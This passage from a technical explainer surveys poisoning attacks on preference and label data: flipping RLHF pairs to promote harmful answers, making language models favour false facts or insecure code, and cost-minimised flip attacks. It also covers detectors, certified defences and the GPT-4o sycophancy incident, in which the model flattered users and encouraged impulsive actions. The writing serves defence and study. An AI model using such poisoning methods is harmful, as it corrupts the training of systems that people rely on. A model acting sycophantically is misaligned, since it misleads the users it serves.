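Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

The model mostly did not repeat the false facts when answering open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. It went back to its earlier answers even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do, such as writing insecure code, than to replace what it knows. The 65% figure therefore overstates the danger to ordinary factual answers, but the coding result is a more practical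 concern.

The training method may matter too. Training on the same poisoned data with DPO instead of KTO produced the attacker's answer in about 11% of two-choice questions and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, although the DPO figures are much lower.

In the financial news experiment, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Adding 100 votes to 10,000 can change the overall share of thumbs-up by at most about one percentage point, and an attacker who votes both up and down can leave it unchanged. An operator might notice 100 votes on one news story from a single account, but they would be harder to spot if they came from 50 accounts. Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences, and they note that commercial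 systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

### Flipping a small share of preference pairs

Wu and colleagues studied attackers who change only the choices to make a reward model rank one target, such as a harmful answer or a poor product, above the alternatives. The experiments started with the outcome that a clean reward model ranked lowest, which should be the hardest to promote. They measured success as the share of other outcomes that the poisoned model ranked below the target.

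| Data | Labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness comparisons for a language model | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Atari video games, best attack | 5% | Nearly 50% |
| Simulated robot, easiest of three | 10% | About 90% |
| Simulated robot, other two | 10% | Just over 50% |

The language-model dataset had about 30,000 pairs, so 0.3% is roughly 90 flips. Wu and colleagues attribute its vulnerability to repetition in the data, which covers a limited set of prompts and answers and includes many comparisons involving answers nearly identical to the target. An attacker who flips those comparisons changes most of what the reward model can learn about the target. A more varied dataset might take more flips to poison. The experiment had only one run because of its cost.

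The damage also spread from the reward model to the language model. With 1% of the labels flipped, the language model chose a randomly selected target answer 93% of the time after RLHF, compared with less than 1% without an attack. For all four types of data, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons changed little.

Wu and colleagues then tried four defences. In the first, they trained a reward model, deleted the pairs with the highest loss and trained again. They set the number of deletions at one and a half times the number of labels the attacker could flip, which a real defender might not know. Two others, including a spectral test, searched for anomalous examples to remove, and the fourth added randomness to the training. None worked consistently, and on the language-model data the attack remained almost 100% effective. This is probably because the false labels near the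 target agree with each other, as with the newsletters in batch B.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) similarly found that detection was ineffective against attackers who add new preference pairs. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the attack's effect.

Later work has made these attacks easier to design. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method for calculating the fewest flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. The method can also search for a way to produce the same reward model as an existing poisoned dataset with fewer flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that, for a simplified class of language models trained with DPO, each flip changes the training update by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. An attacker can therefore work out in advance which flips will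 add up to the desired change.

### Limiting the harm without finding the flips

A defender can use the same result. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai measure how much a flip of each pair could change the training update:

impact = β × (distance between the two answers in feature space)

Here β is a setting of DPO. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers doesn't change the distance between them, so the defender can calculate the impact even from flipped data. Two nearly identical answers have a low impact, because it hardly matters which one the user chose. Without identifying which labels are false, the defence removes or gives less weight to the K pairs with the highest impact, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips.

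The main test flipped 30% of 160,000 preference pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which the paper describes as a stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. It measured how far the trained model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data, where zero means no difference. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest impact, removing them cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The improvement was much smaller when the attacker steered towards a chosen target. The divergence was then 0.118, compared with 0.130 for a model that had the same extra training constraint but kept all the pairs.

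The defence also removes honest choices, and it removes the pairs whose answers differ most. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the loss of clean data and the extra constraint could do more harm than the attack. An operator who expects 0.3% of labels to be false therefore has less to gain from the defence than the stress test suggests. If the operator sets K below the true number of flips, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. The main experiments used simple models on fixed text features, with only preliminary tests of more complex models.

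### How well detectors find poisoned preferences

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to identify preference pairs that may be mislabelled and gives them less weight in training. Its simulations flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, but only on pairs where one answer was better by at least a set margin. The method found 70% of the flips and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the correct pairs at the smallest margin, compared with 98% and 0.5% at the largest. Between 83% and 94% of the flagged pairs had false labels.

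Those results depend partly on how common the flips were. If only 1% of labels were false and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, between 37% and 66% of flags would be correct. If 0.3% were false, which was enough in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, most flags would fall on honest choices even in the best case. The method was also tuned on clean data, which an operator would have to obtain from trusted raters, and the flips did not come from an attacker trying to avoid detection.

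Detectors did far worse against a more careful attack in *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studied preference data for image generators. The attacker exploited the preferences but also altered the examples, so the attack isn't pure label flipping. One detector looked for chosen images with a low reward score, and another for pairs in which the chosen image scored poorly relative to the rejected one.

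| Detector | AUROC | Poisoned pairs found at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Difference between the scores | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

If 100 of 10,000 pairs were poisoned, the first detector at the looser setting would find eight or nine of them and also flag 495 clean pairs. The second detector has a higher AUROC but would find slightly fewer poisoned pairs than random flagging.

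### Separating taste from error

An honest choice can have a high loss because the rater made a mistake or because no single choice is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first case label noise and the second preference ambiguity. For example, 60% of users may prefer a longer answer for its detail while 40% find it too long. Neither group has made a mistake, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent the split by giving the longer answer a slightly higher score. An operator who deleted the minority's choices as errors would make it look as if everyone preferred long answers.

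Asking the same person again helps to separate settled taste from random clicking. Someone with a settled taste will usually make the same choice a week later, whereas someone who clicked at random will repeat it only about half the time. Paid raters can answer repeat questions as part of their work. Repetition doesn't expose an attacker, who can easily repeat a lie, and no test can separate honest from false choices when both produce identical data.

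Even paid raters may not have settled opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference when asked, particularly on questions of value. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so it wouldn't simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A filter meant to remove careless work can change the standard that the model learns. Checking which judgements the filter reverses would help an operator decide whether the remaining labels are better.

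Working conditions might also distort honest labels systematically. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes this as a plausible and testable source of bias. For example, raters at the end of a long shift might start to favour shorter answers. If they all worked for one contractor, a sudden change in their choices could look like coordination.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement in their 2022 work, though they banned a few whose data was very poor. They hoped that varied data would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set. Keeping raters who disagree preserves honest minority tastes, but it leaves in more mistakes and would make it easier for a consistent attacker to skew the data.

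### The GPT-4o update: a failure without an attacker

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It said other changes, including those to memory, may have contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

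The weight given to honest votes can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.92 to 0.74. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.82 to 0.76, even though the votes are the same.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention any false or coordinated votes. Tests for label flipping would probably have found nothing wrong, because the people who voted up an agreeable answer presumably did like it. A rise in thumbs-up labels would have looked like an improvement. A reward model trained on earlier votes would have tended to predict the new ones, and the voters' records would have been ordinary.

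The trial before release also failed to reveal the sycophancy. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and their votes, choices and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision, said it was adding sycophancy tests, and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user feedback and usage data are positive.

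To catch this kind of failure, an operator needs evidence other than users' immediate reactions. For example, trusted reviewers could check a sample of highly rated answers for accuracy and candour, and compare them with highly rated answers from the previous model. OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction in its use of feedback, which would at least count the opinion of users who liked an answer at first but later regretted following it.

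## What to do with flagged labels before retraining

Suppose a batch of 10,000 labels contains 100 flips, and a test catches 90% of flips but also flags 5% of correct labels. It flags 90 flipped labels and 495 correct ones, so only 15% of the flagged labels are flipped. If the batch contained 1,000 flips, the same test would flag 1,350 labels, and two-thirds of them would be flipped. An operator rarely knows how many flips to expect, so acting on every flag automatically is risky.

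### What each response costs

The table shows what happens to the batch with 100 flips. It assumes two classes, and reviewers who err on 3% of messages.

| Response to the 585 flags | Wrong labels used in training | Correct labels lost or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 100 | 0 |
| Hold the whole batch | 0 | 9,900, until release |
| Delete the flagged examples | 10 | 495 |
| Switch them to the other class | 505 | 495 |
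| Give them half weight | Equivalent of 55 | Equivalent of 248 |
| Review them all | 28 | 15 |

Relabelling is the riskiest response because every mistaken flag turns a correct label into a wrong one. With two classes, it reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half the flags are right. Review gives the best balance here, but it takes about five hours at 30 seconds a message.

Dey and Islam's backdoor experiments showed that deleting most of the flipped labels doesn't guarantee a safe model. Giving flagged labels half weight is also weak protection against a concentrated attack like the one in batch B, because no label in the batch contradicts the false ones.

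Instead of flagging labels first, the operator can also use a training method that tolerates errors. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a security guide for AI developers, describes one called TRIM. It trains a model, excludes the examples that contribute most to the loss, and repeats. Like the loss test, it works poorly when the false labels agree with each other.

### If the change was real

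Suppose the operator mistakes the honest spam wave in batch A for an attack and treats 1,000 of its 3,000 spam reports as false.

- **Holding the batch** does little harm if the extra spam is the usual kind, because the existing filter still recognises it and the operator can correct its scores for the new mix. If the extra spam uses new wording and the filter catches only 40% of it, 600 more spam messages reach inboxes each week.
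- **Deleting the reports** leaves 2,000 spam messages among 9,000. If the operator deleted them at random, the filter would still learn what spam looks like, and weighting could restore the true mix. But distance tests pick out the messages that fit the old classes worst, so the new wording would go first.
- **Relabelling** puts the label "good" on a third of the spam. A spammer could hardly ask for more.
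- **Half weight** gives a spam share of about 26%, so the filter adapts to the wave more slowly.
- **Review** delays the reports by a few hours and then confirms them.
- **TRIM** tends to exclude the new spam, which has a high loss because the model hasn't learned it yet.

OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for filtering out examples that deviate strongly and a lower one for investigating those that deviate moderately. It warns that false alarms can remove rare but valid examples. User labels need even more caution, because the honest newsletter reports in batch D had the highest possible distance from checked history. It is therefore better to hold a strongly deviating label for review than to delete it unseen. The operator can usually hold just the disputed group, such as the newsletter reports, and train on the rest.

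### Reject on Negative Impact

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) judges data by its effect on the model. The operator trains the filter with and without the candidate data, compares the two versions on a trusted set, and rejects the data if it reduces accuracy by more than a set limit. (Vassilev and colleagues describe the same method in the NIST report but expand the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest".)

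The original method tests examples one at a time. According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), this means the number of classifiers to train grows in proportion to the size of the training set, and the operator also needs a sizeable clean set for the comparison. If one training run takes a minute, testing 10,000 labels takes about a week. Testing only the 585 flagged labels takes about ten hours, and testing the labels from 50 suspicious accounts, one account at a time, takes less than an hour.

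Testing one label at a time also misses coordinated flips. Suppose a rival falsely reports all 40 copies of a newsletter. If the operator removes any one report, the filter still learns from the other 39 to block the newsletter, so each report seems harmless when tested alone.

Removing all 40 reports together changes the filter, but the operator sees the effect only if the trusted set contains that newsletter. With the newsletter at 0.4% of the mail, a trusted set of 1,000 messages would contain about four copies, and blocking them all would reduce accuracy by only 0.4 points. A trusted set collected before the newsletter launched would contain none.

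*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* presents StingRay, an attack that exploits this weakness by crafting examples that each have a negligible effect but together change one chosen prediction. StingRay alters the inputs rather than the labels, but coordinated label flips can pass the test for the same reason.

The paper also proposes a targeted version of RONI. It starts from a known mistake, such as a newsletter that the filter wrongly blocks, and searches for the training examples responsible. It trains on small subsets so a single example can change the result. This could help an operator investigate a complaint, but only after someone has noticed the mistake. According to the paper, both versions may miss examples that do harm only in combination.

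RONI can also reject data that reflects a genuine label shift. A filter trained on batch A is more likely to classify borderline messages as spam, which can reduce its accuracy on a trusted set with only 20% spam. The operator can correct for this by weighting the trusted messages to match the estimated new proportion of spam. After a concept change, the operator needs to relabel the trusted set before using RONI, or it will reject honest reports that contradict the old labels.

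### Guarantees from noisy labels

Certified defences build a classifier that lets the operator calculate, for each prediction, how many training labels could be flipped, whichever ones they are, without changing that prediction. They don't try to find the flipped labels.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by adding noise to the labels. Imagine training a filter many times, each time flipping every training label at random with probability q. The resulting filters vote on a new message. If the winning class receives a share p of the votes, then r flips by an attacker can't change the result as long as

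r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

With q at 0.4, the formula certifies 19 flips when one class gets 99% of the votes and 6 when it gets 90%. With q at 0.1, it certifies none even at 99%. More noise makes the attacker's flips matter less but also makes the votes closer, so the operator has to balance the two effects when choosing q. A slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips from the same vote.

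Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the repeated training by using a linear classifier, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a lower limit on the winning share directly, so the guarantee holds with certainty and takes little extra time to compute. The guarantee covers only the final classifier, so the features have to come from a source that the attacker's labels can't influence, such as a model trained without labels.

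Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right with a guarantee that a given number of flipped training labels would not change the prediction. On a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, certified accuracy was 81.3% at 23 flips. Without the defence, an attacker who chose the flips separately for each test image could change more than 99% of the predictions with 23 flips or fewer. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels.

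Text was harder. On film reviews, the classifier was only about 79% accurate even before allowing for an attack, partly because most words in a review are unrelated to the writer's opinion. A mail filter could have the same problem.

### Guarantees from separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and takes a vote among the models. The split must not depend on the labels, so that a flip can't move an example to another part. Each flip then affects only one model. If 70 of 100 models vote "spam" and 30 vote "good", an attacker has to change 20 votes to produce a tie, so the result is safe against at least 19 flips.

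A version that learns features from all the examples without using their labels certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 label flips. When the attacker could also add or remove examples, the basic version certified half of the images against only nine changes. The second result is more relevant to a mail operator whose attackers both send and label messages.

The calculation is cautious because it assumes that a single flip can change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips an attacker needs to change the result. Suppose 7 of 10 models vote "spam" and changing any vote takes at least 20 flips. The attacker must change two votes to force a tie, which takes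 at least 40 flips. The older calculation would have assumed that two flips were enough.

This favors using fewer parts. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 models certified a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 flips with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images and come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable with the 300 flips above. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 certified some images at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

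The new calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. For a real network, it is an approximation that improves with width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compare it with two methods from 2025, one that was exact but practical only for a few hundred training examples and another that gave much weaker guarantees.

Other certificates from 2026 cover more kinds of attack. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) allows the attacker to change both inputs and labels. It certified some predictions against changes to up to 3.5% of the training set on the easy task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends guarantees to models that classify linked items, which an operator might use to classify accounts by their connections. Its label-flipping certificate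 works on large graphs.

None of these guarantees would cover batch B, where 10% of the labels are false. A prediction that is guaranteed not to change after 200 false reports also won't change after 200 honest reports from readers who have changed their minds. Certificates therefore suit decisions where stability matters more than quick adaptation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that it can be impossible to defend against attacks on a subpopulation, such as one kind of mail.

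### Planting known flips

An operator can measure how well the whole process works by copying a batch, adding messages whose checked labels it has deliberately flipped, and counting how many of them the checks remove. Reviewers shouldn't know which messages are part of the test. OWASP similarly recommends testing detectors on data known to be poisoned.

The planted flips should resemble the attacks that worry the operator. Suppose the checks find 90 of 100 scattered flips but only 20 of 100 flips on copies of the same newsletter. The average of 55% would be far from the detection rate for either attack. The margins of error on the two rates are about 6 and 8 percentage points. Flips added directly to the data don't test the account checks, so the operator should submit some through test accounts.

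The same method can measure how often the checks reject correct labels. The operator builds a second test batch from verified messages, with 30% spam and every label correct, and counts the rejections. If the checks reject 2% of spam labels in a normal batch and 10% in this one, the process is rejecting correct labels because of label shift. Both tests should use copies kept separate from the real training data.

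### Trial release and return

After retraining, the operator can run the old and new filters on the same mail, as Bursztein recommended, and list the senders whose mail the two filters treat differently. This is more likely to reveal a narrow attack than giving the new filter to a few users. A trial with 1% of users would probably include none of a newsletter's 40 weekly copies, while running both filters on all the mail would cover every copy. It would also double the computing for as long as the trial lasts.

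A trial can still miss an attack, so the operator should keep the old filter ready to redeploy. Marshall and colleagues advise quarantining the bad data and retraining, but the operator can do this only if they have recorded which batches trained each filter, and who submitted each label and when.

The drawback of going back to an old filter is that it hasn't learned about recent spam. If an attacker has added 100 false reports a week for 20 weeks, the last filter trained without them is 20 weeks old. Retraining on the genuine labels from those weeks would be better, but the operator has to identify them first.

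### What guidance and law ask for

Few official documents discuss false user labels directly. The table lists the closest points in the main ones.

| Document | What it names | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's threat-modelling guide (2019) | User-supplied inputs and false malware submissions | Daily checks of the training data, RONI, voting among models, quarantine and retraining |
| NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) | Label flipping and label cleaning | Cleaning data before training, robust training, access controls and records of data's origin |
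| Joint guidance on AI data security (May 2025) | User feedback | Validation whenever new feedback enters a model, and cleaning before every training run |
| OWASP's guide | Fake reviews and feedback used to train language models | Anomaly checks, version control, restricted access and the ability to roll data back |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Training data in general, and feedback loops | Measures against data poisoning in high-risk systems |

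The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues is the most specific about labels. It lists the relabelling method of Paudice and colleagues and the noise method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but its guidance is voluntary and it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

According to the joint guidance co-written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), slow changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. Speed is weak evidence on its own, as it was with the newsletter reports.

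Article 15 is the only legally binding item in the table. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also address the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since that month had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary spam filter is unlikely to count as high-risk.

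### An order of checks

For a weekly batch of 10,000 messages, it makes sense to run the automatic checks first and have people review what remains. The review times below assume 30 seconds per message.

| Order | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the label counts with past batches, including a running sum for slow changes | Seconds of computing |
| 2 | Estimate the class mix without the submitted labels and compare it with them | One pass of the reference classifier, and about 1,000 checked messages to measure its errors |
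| 3 | Look for unusual patterns by account, sender and time, and check for recent changes to buttons or rules | Minutes of computing, if the records exist |
| 4 | Score each label's distance from its class, corrected for the new mix | One pass to compute features, and possibly a public encoder |
| 5 | Review a random sample of 299 labels | About 2.5 hours |
| 6 | Review the flagged labels, starting with groups that share a sender or related accounts | About 15 minutes for 30 labels from one group, or 5 hours for all 585 flags |
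| 7 | Hold disputed groups, and delete or correct only the labels that reviewers reject | Delay for any honest reports in those groups |
| 8 | Train with and without each disputed group and compare the results on a trusted set that includes similar mail | One extra training run per group |
| 9 | Run the old and new filters on the same mail and review the senders they treat differently | Double computing, and a few days' delay |
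| 10 | Release the new filter and keep the old one, with its data and label records | Storage |

An operator could repeat the planted-flip tests a few times a year and after any change to the checks, rather than every week. This would take a few hundred checked messages and the time to review them.
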